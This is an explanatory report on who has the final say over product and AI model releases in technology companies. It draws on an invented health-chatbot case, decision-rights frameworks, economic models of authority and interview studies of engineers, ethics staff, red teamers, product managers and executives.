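# Who has the final say on safety in technology product companies

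## What does it mean to have the final say on safety?

A technology company makes a release decision whenever it makes a product or an AI model available to the public or only to its own staff. Most release decisions are uncontested, but sometimes one person in the company believes the product could hurt people and another wants to ship it on the planned date. When people inside the company disagree, whoever can decide whether the product ships, changes or stops has final decision authority. Safety here means freedom from unacceptable harm to users or others, whether or not the product works as intended.

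Suppose a company plans to launch a chatbot in two weeks. A tester tells the chatbot that her calf is sore and swollen, and it recommends stretching and a massage without asking whether she has just taken a long flight, even though the cause could be a blood clot. She rewords the question fifty times, and three of the answers could lead a patient with a clot to stay home when she should be in hospital. Everyone at the company accepts the transcripts, but they disagree about whether three bad answers in fifty are enough reason to delay the launch.

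Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes a real counterpart to this example, Copilot Health, a service that answers health questions. One concern was that a user might ask about calf pain without mentioning a long-haul flight. Microsoft's team designed the product to ask follow-up questions, and more than 250 clinicians helped evaluate it before some US adults got access in May 2026. The invented company has found its problem two weeks before launch, so any fix might delay the release.

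### Who takes part in a release decision

A product manager sets the chatbot's priorities and schedule, deciding which user problem the team takes up next and in what order it builds features. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (Yoo, Watkins and colleagues, 2026) sets out which job on a technology team controls which decision, and it describes the product manager's job as one that relies on influence. Product managers usually have no formal authority over the engineers and designers who build the features.

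Engineers have a good deal of power because they judge what is feasible and what a change will cost. Yoo and colleagues point out that a feature engineers consider expensive often drops out of the plan without anyone formally deciding against it. The same can happen to a safety fix. If engineers say that repairing the chatbot's medical answers will take six weeks, they have gone a long way towards settling the argument, though nobody will call their estimate a decision. Data scientists have a similar but less visible influence because they choose the thresholds at which a system acts, such as how sure a filter must be before the chatbot declines a medical question.

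Safety staff are the people whose job is to find and reduce harm from a product. Trust and safety staff deal with abuse, fraud and self-harm content on a live service, responsible AI staff review products against the company's stated commitments, and red teams attack a model before release to find its faults. Lawyers advise on what the law allows, and policy staff write the rules for users. Executives set everyone else's targets, and the board of directors oversees the executives. At Microsoft, a council of corporate vice-presidents meets quarterly to oversee responsible AI, and the programme's leaders report regularly to a committee of the board. A body that meets quarterly can set policy, but it will not catch a problem two weeks before a launch unless someone calls a special meeting.

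On paper, companies follow much the same path from design to launch. Microsoft's teams identify risks, measure them, put safeguards in place, go through a review before release and monitor the product afterwards. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes nearly the same sequence, but starts with research and policy-writing. Microsoft examines some systems more closely, in a separate "Sensitive Use" review, if they could, for instance, cause serious injury or affect someone's access to healthcare. Copilot Health went through this review. The invented chatbot might well not have had one, because nobody designed it to give medical advice.

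### Advising, blocking and approving

Suppose the head of safety reads the tester's transcripts and wants to delay. What happens next depends on which decision right the head of safety holds, and people often confuse these rights.

The weakest form is the right to give advice. Bain & Company's *Who has the "D"?* describes a scheme that the consultancy sells for assigning roles in a decision. Advisers have "input", which means that whoever makes the recommendation should consider their views but need not follow them. If safety staff at the chatbot company may only advise, the head of safety writes a memo, and the product manager reads it and decides. The product manager can ship the chatbot on time even if the head of safety advised against it. People don't always accept this role easily. The paper also describes a unit of the chipmaker Intel in which one planning manager got the decision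 over the product roadmap. Some of the general managers left with only input kept second-guessing that manager until the head of the unit reinforced the new roles.

A required review is often no stronger than advice, because it obliges the team to submit to an examination without settling what happens if the examination goes badly. The *Application Security Review Process* in the handbook of GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, describes its security review as "non-blocking", meaning that the team that owns the feature should carry on with its plan while the reviewers work. This is reasonable in that it spares the team a wait, but an outsider who hears that "every feature can get a security review" may well assume that the reviewer can stop a launch. In the chatbot case, a mandatory review of this kind would produce an accurate description of the dangerous answers without changing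 the launch date.

A veto is the power to block a release that others want, but not to order one. If the head of safety has a veto, the chatbot can't launch until the head of safety agrees, but the veto doesn't settle what changes would make it acceptable. Even a firm veto therefore tends to end in bargaining. The product manager might offer to switch off medical topics, or to launch to a few hundred users first, and the head of safety can keep refusing until an offer is good enough.

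Approval is the permission that a release needs before it can go ahead. When safety staff say no, withholding approval has the same effect as a veto, but the two differ when staff say nothing. If the chatbot is due out in two weeks and they haven't finished testing by then, the launch waits if it needs their approval, but goes ahead if they only hold a veto and haven't used it. The most senior body doesn't always hold the right to approve. At Google, the Launch Review forum of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, approves model releases, while a council of senior managers and members of the parent company's board makes recommendations on the long-term development of AI.

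### Escalation, override and risk acceptance

Escalation means taking a disagreement to someone with more authority. An override is a decision by someone more senior to go ahead despite the safety staff's objection. Bain's scheme includes both. Anyone who uses a veto must either offer an alternative or take the issue to the one person who decides, so this "veto" is really a power to escalate.

Microsoft's *Phase 5*, the release stage of the company's security procedures as of 2012, shows how all these rights can fit together. A team was supposed to plan a final security review four to six weeks before release. A security advisor could pass the product, pass it with recorded exceptions, or refuse to pass it. If the advisor refused, the product could not ship, and the team had to fix what it could or take the matter to higher management. To do the latter, the advisor and the team wrote a joint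 report on the risk and the business reasons for accepting it. The report typically went to the executive in charge of the business unit and the executive responsible for security and privacy. Microsoft did not specify who would decide if those two disagreed.

Now suppose a vice-president above the chatbot team can override the head of safety. The head of safety refuses to approve the launch, the product manager escalates, and the vice-president hears both and decides to launch. The vice-president had final decision authority all along, even if the ordinary steps of the review don't mention the role. The veto still delayed the launch and forced a senior person to look at the transcripts and choose.

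Whether a safety concern reaches the person with the final say depends largely on who may escalate it. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQ's* defines a dissenting opinion as a disagreement that an individual thinks is important enough for higher management to review and decide, and that the individual asks to have on record, so the dissenter starts the escalation. If only the product manager can escalate at a chatbot company, a tester whose boss dismisses the transcripts has nowhere else to take them.

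Risk acceptance is a named person's recorded decision to proceed with a known risk. Unlike an override, it doesn't require anyone to have objected, and it makes someone responsible for the hazard. A US Defense Department instruction, quoted in Air Force slides hosted by NDIA (2015), a defence industry association, requires a programme manager to document who accepted a known risk before exposing people to it. For high risks, that person is the Component Acquisition Executive, a very senior purchasing official. The military's system safety standard, reproduced by the reference site AcqNotes, also requires a representative of the users to formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. A consumer chatbot has no obvious counterpart to that representative. A vice-president can also override the head of safety verbally, leaving no record of what risk the company took or who took it.

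Someone can be accountable for safety without being able to stop a launch. Yoo and colleagues note that the National Health Service in England requires both the manufacturer of health software and the organisation deploying it to name a Clinical Safety Officer, a senior clinician who answers for the safety documentation. This responsibility does not by itself give the officer a veto.

### Formal and real authority

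The rules about who can override whom may not identify the person who actually decides. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, "the right to decide", from real authority, which is effective control over what happens. A boss who lacks information can have formal authority without real authority.

Their model has a boss and a subordinate who face several possible projects. The projects look identical until somebody studies them, and at least one would turn out very badly. The boss learns what they are worth with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e; each can raise that probability by working harder, at a rising cost. If the boss is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If she isn't and the subordinate is, she accepts his recommendation, since their interests overlap to some degree and a blind choice could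 be much worse. If neither knows anything, no project goes ahead. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, the boss can expect:

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

B is her gain from her favourite project, and α, a number above 0 and up to 1, is the fraction of that gain she can expect when the subordinate picks his own favourite. The subordinate has real authority whenever he is informed and she is not, which happens with probability (1 − E) × e. In a made-up example, if the vice-president knows enough to judge one launch in five and the product team knows enough to judge nine in ten, the team's recommendation settles 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of launches, even though the vice-president has the right to overrule every one of them.

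Overload makes E small. Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026, or about ten every working day, and no executive could study that many. Urgency also makes E small. Aghion and Tirole remark that company directors and outside thesis examiners who wait for the documents before getting involved usually rubber-stamp them. A vice-president who first hears about the swollen calf ten days before launch is in much the same position.

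The subordinate also chooses what to pass on. In the model, he helps inform his boss only if he expects to gain more from her informed choice than from keeping real authority himself. When their aims diverge enough, he does better to stay quiet. A product manager whose bonus depends on the launch date might report "minor issues in health answers" and leave out the transcripts. Closer supervision has a drawback, because a subordinate who expects his boss to overrule him has less reason to find things out. If that carries over to safety work, testers may search less thoroughly when a vice-president keeps overruling them.

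Splitting authority between several bosses can strengthen or weaken their control over a subordinate. Bosses with conflicting interests may be more likely to use a veto, and each has more reason to study the matter herself. When they decide more collegially, a subordinate can sometimes get his way by playing them off against each other.

Aghion and Tirole deduced all this from assumptions and observed no product launches. One assumption fits the chatbot badly. In their model, no project goes ahead when nobody is informed, whereas a product with a launch date ships unless somebody stops it, so an uninformed vice-president lets it through. They also discuss a closer variant, in which the subordinate starts work without permission and the boss can halt it later at some loss. She then steps in only when the expected damage exceeds that loss. Stopping the chatbot at the design stage might have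 wasted an afternoon's work. Stopping it two weeks before launch also wastes the advertising and breaks promises to customers, so the vice-president will use the same formal power less often.

### Why the answer is hard to find

Rules can also become ineffective through what the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, called decoupling, a lasting gap between an organisation's policies and what its people do. They argued that organisations adopt offices and programmes, including safety programmes, partly because the outside world expects them, and that having a programme earns legitimacy whether or not it works. When a programme would interfere with daily business, people keep it on paper but work around it, and inspection becomes ceremonial. At the chatbot company, policy might require safety staff to review every launch, but the reviewer might receive the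 form only on the afternoon of the launch. This can happen without anyone lying, and Meyer and Rowan thought the good faith involved was "in no way fraudulent". They were thinking mainly of schools and hospitals, where results are hard to measure. A software company can easily count its sales, but injuries that didn't happen are much harder to count, so its safety work is probably more exposed to decoupling than the rest of the business.

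An outsider will struggle to find out who decided about the chatbot. The meeting with the vice-president was confidential and left only a few emails and perhaps a slide deck. Such records tend to come out through lawsuits, leaks or official inquiries, mostly after something has gone wrong. The information companies publish voluntarily is of limited help. Microsoft's account of Copilot Health covers the risks, the tests and the gradual rollout, but it doesn't mention any argument over whether to launch, though there may not have been one.

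The organisation chart is easier to obtain, but it shows only formal authority. Meyer and Rowan described it as part of a blueprint for an organisation's activities, which they distinguished sharply from the daily work. The chatbot company's chart would show the vice-president above the product manager, but not the engineers' estimate of six weeks or the page of the safety memo at which the vice-president stopped reading. Asking people directly can produce conflicting answers. Meyer and Rowan observed that when asked who decides what schools teach, any number of parties, from governments to individual teachers, may say that they do. At technology companies, engineers, product managers and executives each give a different answer about who has the final say on safety.

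## Whom do engineers, product managers and executives name as the decision-maker?

In existing research, engineers mostly name managers as the decision-maker, ethics staff name product managers, and product managers name the leaders above them. Executives' views are harder to establish because few researchers have interviewed any. These findings apply to safety only roughly, since most of the studies asked about "ethics" or "responsible AI", which covers privacy, bias and military use as well as physical harm. Hardly any asked directly who decides whether a product ships.

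### Engineers

In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were supposed to work on, and what happened next. In summer 2022, 115 people answered the survey, and 21 of them gave interviews. They had an average of 17 years of coding experience and worked at firms ranging from fewer than ten employees to more than a thousand. Military uses were the most common concern (17 respondents), followed by privacy, advertising and surveillance.

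An engineer who wanted something changed usually had to convince somebody else. Widder and colleagues describe these people as "decision-makers like engineering or product managers", and the engineers' stories also include senior management and, for contractors, the client. One engineer had to write a feature that rounded down the GPS coordinates of properties when checking whether they qualified for insurance. He realised the rounding would wrongly deny some people cover, and suggested that the software answer "maybe" for properties near a boundary so someone could check them. The client told him she didn't care and he just needed to do it. His manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. Another engineer's boss wanted an app to show where workers were at all times, although most of them had installed it on their own phones. The engineer proposed switching the tracking off whenever workers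 left the site. His manager agreed that the company shouldn't monitor people's comings and goings, but said the fix was too much work and refused to approve it.

The engineer with the insurance problem got a different response on another job, where he reported a possible fault in simulations of lifting cranes. Several high-profile crane accidents had made everyone nervous, and the company investigated until it found a data entry error. He was presumably about as persuasive both times, but the people above him wanted this problem fixed more, as one would expect if the decision was theirs rather than his.

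Concerns were also harder to resolve when they called more of the business into question. Widder and colleagues distinguish concerns about a bug, a deliberate feature, a whole product and the company's reason for existing. An engineer at a payday lender thought that raising his concern would amount to asking the founders to close the company. Many safety problems are closer to the crane case, since nobody intended the harm, but a product that can't be made safe before its launch date begins to resemble the payday lender case.

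Still, the engineers had some power. One of them, who worked on hospital software, believed that a rushed update would endanger patients. He refused to do it and told his manager to write him up or fire him, and management reconsidered whether the update was necessary. He had no formal veto, but for a while he had something close to one. A machine learning researcher was worried about a project to identify people from their faces. He talked his managers into a system that only checks whether two pictures show the same person, partly by telling them that the team had too few people for the original plan. He was deliberately using the influence over estimates that Yoo and colleagues attribute to engineers. Another respondent, who had to build a way around spam filters, deliberately made it work badly. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, these engineers had some real authority, because their managers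 depended on them to know what was feasible.

*The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), based on interviews with 40 developers, concludes that they have some authority to intervene for ethical reasons but often don't realise how many ethical decisions they make. A developer who sets the threshold at which a chatbot declines a medical question probably thinks of this as tuning, not as an ethical decision.

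People who have authority also don't always use it. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports on a survey of 421 developers by researchers in Oslo. In the survey, 74% said they would build a feature that restricted certain freedoms, such as a security tool for watching citizens, and more than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. If about three in four developers will comply, a manager can often replace one who refuses. Some of Widder's respondents saw this happen. One turned down a contract, saw the company hire someone else, and wondered whether it would have been better to take the work and do it badly.

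Even a product's designers can be unsure who had the final say on it. Heriot-Watt University has published extracts from interviews with product designers that raise this question, though about sustainable design rather than safety. When asked who took responsibility for the final design of a product he had worked on, a British designer named a senior colleague, whom he guessed you would call the chief technology officer, and said this man "probably" held on to the responsibility. A designer in the Netherlands said she had no power over the final decision, because the company could turn down the recycled material she wanted if it cost too much.

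### Ethics staff

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Four worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics, and the researchers included them to learn how colleagues saw the ethics staff. The companies had between about 6,000 and several hundred thousand employees.

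According to the ethics staff, power usually lay with product managers, because they bring together the people and money that a product needs. Somebody had to pay to replace a flawed dataset, and find the time and staff for a fairness evaluation, which tests whether a model works equally well for different groups of people. When the company had set nothing aside for this work, the ethics staff tried to fund it from the product team's budget. Few product managers disputed that the harm was real, but they could still settle the matter by saying they had no time for the work. One interviewee said that nobody was antagonistic, but that teams would say they had no time because they had to get to launch.

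Under the heading "Power Lies with Product", Ali and colleagues conclude that the authority to make product decisions comes from product managers. Their interviews suggest that this authority had limits. Senior leaders set the launch dates to beat investors' expectations, so product managers could only decide how to use the time before the deadline. The ethics staff also complained about people well above the product managers. A former engineer and ethics worker said that sometimes no vice-president would speak up for the ethics team if it meant getting in the way of a launch. Another interviewee wanted leaders to let ethics staff order changes before launch, a power that a product manager presumably couldn't have granted. The ethics staff seem to have named product managers mainly because those were the people they had to bargain with.

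A small minority of interviewees said that product teams at their companies had to fill in an impact assessment at the start, and that a committee had to review and approve any product that counted as a "sensitive use". These interviewees would presumably name the committee as the decision-maker. Most of the others said there was no such formal process for ethics.

Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at the largest technology companies and asked about the ethics teams there. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their company. Six acquaintances are too few to establish a rate, but their replies cast some doubt on the idea that product managers weigh the ethics staff's advice and then decide, since five of the six didn't know there was any advice to weigh.

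### Product managers

Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, asked product managers about their role in the responsible use of generative AI. They interviewed 25 product managers in the United States, mostly at technology companies, and surveyed 303 people working in product management in several countries. About half of the survey respondents were product managers or product leads, and the rest had jobs such as product marketing or design.

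Smith and colleagues define a "gatekeeper" as someone who uses independent judgement to decide whether a product goes ahead. Earlier researchers, including Ali and Widder, had described product managers as gatekeepers, based on accounts from the people who work with them. The product managers saw themselves more as "guardrails", who keep a product within standards set by more senior people. They relied on other teams to tell them about ethical problems, and often left the decisions about those problems to managers above them.

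Some went further and assumed that the decision had already been made. One interviewee, whom the researchers call Peter, inferred this from how many teams and how much bureaucracy a product goes through before it reaches the market: "I guess I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this." Smith and colleagues heard this assumption mostly from people at larger companies with more specialised departments. One product manager, however, had a record of approval to rely on. His company used a tool that recorded where each dataset came from and on what terms, and once someone had approved the data, a number went into the product's record for security or compliance staff to look up.

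The product managers also had little incentive to look for problems. Jae, an interviewee, said promotions depended heavily on shipping, so anyone who stopped a product without explaining how to move forward was also blocking someone's promotion. Several interviewees wanted senior leaders to say clearly that responsible AI mattered, and one thought employees would feel freer to raise concerns if leaders did.

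The survey offers some numbers on this. Respondents ticked which of eight responsible practices they followed, such as protecting private data or adversarial testing, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. They also ticked whether their organisation had committed leaders, responsible AI principles, a policy on generative AI, or clear incentives. Smith and colleagues then used logistic regression, a statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate how strongly each condition went with each practice at firms of similar size in the same industry. The results are odds ratios, where a value of 1 means no association:

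| Condition at the organisation | Odds ratios across the eight practices |
|---|---|
| Committed leadership | 1.94 to 4.42 |
| Responsible AI principles | 1.83 (data privacy) to 7.06 (training) |
| Generative AI policy | 2.20 (audits) to 14.44 (adversarial testing) |

Incentives were also associated with most of the practices, but for data privacy and for transparency measures, such as documenting a model, the association was too weak to distinguish from chance. This fits the guardrail account fairly well, because a product manager can read a supplier's privacy terms alone in an afternoon but needs someone senior to pay for a team of testers.

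Smith and colleagues describe the largest figure as making a practice "up to fourteen times more likely", which is a common misreading of an odds ratio. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

odds = p ÷ (1 − p)

Suppose that 5% of people at organisations without a policy do adversarial testing. Their odds are 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 14.44 gives odds of 0.76, or a probability of 0.76 ÷ 1.76, which is about 43%. That is between eight and nine times as likely, while fourteen times as likely would be over 70%. The gap between the odds ratio and the ratio of probabilities grows as the starting percentage rises. From 20%, the same odds ratio gives about 78%, which is less than four times as likely, and fourteen times 20% would exceed 100%.

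Even 43% is much higher than 5%, but the estimate is probably imprecise because only 14.2% of respondents, about 43 people, did any adversarial testing. The policy also may not be the cause of the increase. Smith and colleagues suggest that a company may introduce a policy and adversarial testing together as parts of one plan, in which case writing the policy alone would achieve much less.

The survey also provides little evidence about release decisions. Smith and colleagues list delaying a shipment among the actions that need an organisation's support, but it wasn't one of the practices respondents could tick. People could also qualify for the study just by using generative AI in their daily work, so a respondent might have been thinking about a chatbot that drafts marketing emails. The evidence that product managers are guardrails therefore comes mostly from the 25 interviews, in which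 the researchers asked who sets the requirements for responsible AI and who has to implement them. A product manager could truthfully answer that leaders set the requirements and still be the person who decides, at release, whether the product meets them.

### Executives

Very few studies interview executives about who decides. The most revealing account comes from a director at a very large technology company, whom Ali and colleagues call Siva. When they asked whether he had ever consulted his company's fairness team, he bristled and said he hadn't needed to, because a small team couldn't keep auditing every product. "Each team has its own standards and procedures," he said, and the company reviewed launches and had metrics for them. He also said he had never noticed an ethical problem around the time of a launch, because the company was well managed. But academics had criticised the company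 several times, including his part of it, for racial bias in its algorithms.

Siva, a director, said the decision rests below him, with the product teams and their launch reviews. He is only one person, though, and directors are usually a few levels below the people who run a company.

Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 people at 13 companies, including four managers or executives, for *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*. They report that senior individuals have "some, but not full, power" to make responsible AI a higher priority. One person's wishes had been enough when that person was powerful, when the company was hierarchical, or when it was small and its leaders agreed. One interviewee suggested that executives sometimes hold back to avoid setting a precedent that people will hold them to later, which would also be a reason to avoid recording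 a risk acceptance. But the paper arranges its findings by theme, so readers can't separate the four managers' and executives' own views from the ten scientists' and engineers' views of them.

Founders of small companies often have the final say on everything, so they should be good people to ask. *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports interviews with founders of AI start-ups, but the questions were mainly about the company's aims, technology, funding and social or ethical implications, and less about who decides when people disagree about a release. *Achieving Responsible AI through ESG* (2024) draws on interviews at 28 companies and covers how their boards oversee AI. The interviewers were experts in sustainable investing, some of them investors, so the companies had a reason to make their oversight sound orderly.

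Otherwise, executives mostly appear in surveys. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (2024), for instance, surveyed only board members, chief executives and people in other listed senior roles. Futurum's *C-Suite Executives Dominate AI Decision-Making as Strategy Becomes Priority* (2025) reports on 876 executives. Chief executives led AI decisions most often, in 22.8% of cases, and chief technology officers led them in 21.7%.

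Boards and executives also disagree with each other about who should lead AI. In a survey of 108 executives and directors by the consultancy Pearl Meyer, 90% of board members said that leading AI was the job of the C-suite, the company's top executives, but the executives saw it differently (Gerut, 2026, *Boards say the C-suite owns the AI strategy. The C-suite doesn’t agree*). Four months later, Gerut (2026), in *Companies are spending trillions on AI*, again found top executives unclear about who owns decisions on AI. *Strategic Integration of Artificial Intelligence in the C-Suite* (2024) argues that no single executive is formally accountable for AI across the whole enterprise.

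The surveys cover who leads a company's use of AI, which doesn't establish who can stop a launch. A chief executive can lead AI use without ever hearing about a safety problem such as the swollen calf, and a vice-president may be able to cancel the chatbot even if nobody is in charge of AI across the company.

### Why the answers differ

| Who spoke | What the researchers asked about | Where the speakers placed the decision |
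|---|---|---|
| Software engineers (Widder and colleagues) | Getting an ethical concern resolved | Managers and clients |
| Ethics staff (Ali and colleagues) | Obstacles to their work | Product managers, working to leaders' deadlines |
| Product managers (Smith and colleagues) | Using generative AI responsibly | Senior leaders and specialist teams |
| One director (Ali and colleagues) | Consulting the fairness team | Product teams and launch reviews |
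| Board members (Gerut) | Who leads AI | Top executives |

There may still be a decision-maker even though everyone in the table names someone else, because they were answering different questions. Suppose that a vice-president sets the launch date, a product manager divides up the time before it, and an engineer builds what the product manager asks for. The engineer will say that the product manager decides, the product manager will say that the vice-president does, and both will be right about who turns down their own requests. The first three rows are therefore compatible with an ordinary chain of command. The director's answer is harder to fit in, because he named someone below him, while the others named someone above them.

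That mismatch could lead to diffusion of responsibility, in which each person does less because they assume someone else is dealing with the problem. If Peter and Siva worked at the same company, Peter would trust that specialist teams had approved his product, while Siva would see no need for specialists because each product team has its own standards. The product could launch without anyone having examined it for harm, and both men would be satisfied with the process. This is more plausible given that five product managers had never heard of an ethics team. But even if nobody checked the product, someone might still have the power to stop it.

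A less charitable explanation is that people name someone else to protect themselves. The Heriot-Watt extracts offer some support for this. When the interviewer asked a designer in the Netherlands who was responsible for a product's sustainability, she answered as if accused and explained why it couldn't be her. A designer from Brazil, who was asked the milder question of who is responsible for products in general, discussed several candidates and ended up including nearly everyone. A third, in Germany, was asked whether she felt responsible. She said yes, absolutely, and mentioned a lot of guilt. These were different people, so the wording may not explain the difference, but anyone who asks an engineer "who was responsible?" should expect some defensiveness.

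Self-protection doesn't explain the engineers' accounts very well, though. Several of Widder's interviewees resigned or risked dismissal, and one was so distressed by what he had to build that he threw up in the parking lot before work. Someone who only wanted an excuse could have found one without risking their job. Peter also admitted that he just trusted his colleagues, which isn't flattering to him. Self-protection explains Siva's account better, given the public criticism of his company, although he may really never have heard about a problem. Ethics staff also have a motive to say they lack authority, since that would explain why their work changed so little.

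Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, tried to separate these explanations. In interviews with 27 AI professionals, they marked 23 passages about responsibility spreading out within an organisation, 13 about people actively shifting blame, and three about "nominal responsibility", where the person responsible on paper has no power to intervene. They warn that the counts show how much material supports each idea, not how common it is. They also found that spreading responsibility tends to enable blame-shifting, because every additional party is another one to blame. Both could therefore occur in the same launch, and asking people afterwards would not easily distinguish them.

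The choice of interviewees probably distorts these findings more than evasive answers do. Widder and colleagues recruited people who had an ethical concern to report, so engineers whose managers had quickly fixed a problem had less reason to reply. Only one of their interviewees worked at one of the largest technology companies at the time. Most were contractors or worked for business suppliers or for companies outside the technology industry, which helps to explain why clients feature so heavily. Smith and colleagues found some of their product managers through a large Californian technology company that passed the invitation to its staff and partners, and Google funded the research. The company was not to see the answers, but people who volunteer for a study of responsible AI are likely to care about it more than most. The study of 28 companies began with more than 100 invitations. Companies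 that declined were reluctant to disclose their practices and often said that their responsible AI work was immature, so the work of those that took part was probably more advanced.

Secrecy also affected the samples. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews. Many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or on the advice of company lawyers, and four of the 25 refused to be recorded. Some of the missing people may have had worse experiences to report, but a company with strict agreements could also have a strict review process that its staff can't describe to outsiders.

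The most serious gap in these studies is that they included almost no one whose job is to certify that a product is safe. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) interviewed 26 professionals in the United States, recruiting only people whose work centred on AI ethics. It did not seek out legal or policy teams, and it notes that many trust and safety staff don't work on AI ethics at all. Ali's interviewees contrasted their informal work with their companies' checks on privacy and security. The security advisor in Microsoft's 2012 procedure, who could refuse to pass a product, would have described a different distribution of power from an ethics worker who has to ask for a share of the product team's budget. The studies therefore don't establish whether a safety engineer at an AI developer has as little authority as the ethics staff they interviewed, or more.

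Asking everyone involved in the same disputed launch would resolve much of this, but none of these studies does so. Murali Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI*, did mix the roles, interviewing a head of AI development, a senior product manager and five technical staff. But the seven came from companies ranging from 10 to 10,000 people, so the product manager's account can't be checked against her own boss's.

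## What happens when safety staff object to a launch?

When safety staff object to a launch, they usually end up negotiating with the product team, and the product ships with some of the changes they wanted. In interviews with researchers, safety staff described many compromises, postponed fixes and ignored findings, but few launches that were stopped. They did best when they could draw on the authority of someone else, such as a lawyer or a senior executive.

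*Minimum Viable Ethics*, by Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, examines these negotiations through 26 interviews with ethics staff at eight companies, held between February and July 2023. Half of the interviewees worked at social media companies and half at companies that sell mainly to other businesses. The researchers asked what practices the staff had introduced and, separately, whether any products had changed as a result.

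### From finding a problem to fixing it

The staff had far more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. Measuring a problem doesn't interfere with what the product team wants, but fixing it may delay the launch or remove a feature. One engineer's team had built a fairness metric into its company's A/B testing platform, which compares versions of a product on live users. "Getting it included is one thing," the engineer said, "having people take action on it is another."

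Ethics staff needed the product team's cooperation even to measure how a product behaved. One interviewee had to write scripts that scraped a product's output, because the product team hadn't given the ethics staff access to a version that behaved like the real one. Another tried to track launch dates, but product teams sometimes kept them secret. Some models had no usable documentation because the people who built them had left. At the invented chatbot company, the tester who found the swollen calf problem would have had only a suspicion if she hadn't been able to talk to the chatbot.

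One applied scientist said their team had three months to reduce the harms of a high-priority product. The scientist paraphrased the instructions as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best," though the managers may have put it more politely. The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, so a lack of rules doesn't explain these instructions.

The same scientist described a dispute over a generative AI product. The ethics team wanted to restrict some sensitive inputs and outputs because people might misuse them. The product team refused because it thought the feature was exciting and easy to sell. After some discussion, the product team accepted the ethics team's more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system but left the disputed feature unchanged.

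How much safer this compromise made the product depends on how much of the risk came from the disputed feature. If that feature accounted for 80% of the expected harm, the other recommendations could remove only the remaining 20%, even if they worked perfectly. Product teams will naturally concede whatever is easiest for them to give up, and there is no reason to expect those concessions to cover the worst risks.

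Other compromises were about timing. Staff at several companies agreed to spread fixes over a few releases, with only the essential ones due before the first. One interviewee found that product teams nearly always thought about responsible AI at the very end. The interviewee therefore concentrated on fixes that could still work then, and spent less time recommending bigger ones, such as collecting new data. Late fixes can be crude. One company introduced a blocklist across all its systems before public demonstrations of some major products, and the blocklist broke several of those systems.

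A postponed fix may also come too late. Interviewees at different companies said people inside the company had known beforehand about some of the problems that dominated the news after a generative AI release, but nobody had made fixing them a priority. This wasn't always negligence, because some staff thought they couldn't anticipate everything and the company had to see how people used the product.

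In a dispute over a launch, a product manager can forecast that a feature will improve the company's main metric by 20% this quarter, while the ethics staff have to describe a harm that hasn't happened. In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) studied "ethics owners", the employees whom companies make responsible for ethics, through 17 interviews and observation of the industry. They found that companies sometimes treated engineers as the best judges of whether a hypothetical harm was technically possible, which let the engineers dismiss it as unrealistic. One interviewee recalled an internal negotiation over whether to take on a client whose project might conflict with the company's goals, and said it was about "the mechanics and politics" and never really about ethics.

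### Pressure on the testers

Managers sometimes pressure testers before testing is over. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who red team generative AI or work closely with those who do. Ten worked at technology companies, five were university researchers, and two worked on government projects. Eleven described red teaming that began only after developers had built the software, and four described it starting just before public release. A serious finding at that stage can mean expensive rework, so the people who would have to pay for the rework have a reason not to want such a finding.

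One red teamer at an outside contractor said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss was already hinting that they should let the blue team, which defends the system, win because this would "avoid a lot of potential trouble later on". Another contractor was testing weather prediction software. His team got in through a back door, paused the sensors linked to the AI system, and produced fake reports of weather disasters. The leaders at first thought the fake reports might be good for promotion on social media, but later they were furious and ordered the team to stop the attacks. The team had found a flaw in the system's architecture that the defenders couldn't fix.

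Ren and colleagues call this organisational resistance, and found it was strongest when a finding challenged the basic design, which matches the experience of Widder's engineers. The red teams were also in a weak position to insist. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Managers could also limit the tests in advance. One told a red team to avoid attacks already documented online because the engineers would have fixed those, so the test would not reveal any that they hadn't.

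This sort of pressure affects the decision even if nobody overrides an objection. If a red team holds back, the vice-president receives a report with few findings and can approve the launch in good faith, leaving no record that anyone accepted a risk.

These accounts come only from the testers, not their bosses. The interviewees were on average 26 years old, and more than half had been red teaming for less than a year, so they may have misread some hints. Some of their work also had little to do with preventing injury. One tester had a government list of four or five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether a chatbot would repeat them. Not every organisation resisted. A team testing an AI therapy product arranged for a human counsellor to follow up when a test user showed signs of distress.

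### The case for letting product managers decide

The scientist who heard that the findings didn't matter still thought product managers should decide. The scientist was frustrated that product teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but said that "ultimately this is the right way for it to be done". The ethics staff's job was to explain how important their metrics were, but the model also had to be useful and not cost too much to run.

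Nobody else in *Minimum Viable Ethics* put it that directly, but about a third of the interviewees saw their main contribution as giving product teams accurate information, and didn't think they had the background to settle the trade-offs. Some had probably just got used to not owning the product, though the researchers thought several sincerely endorsed this role.

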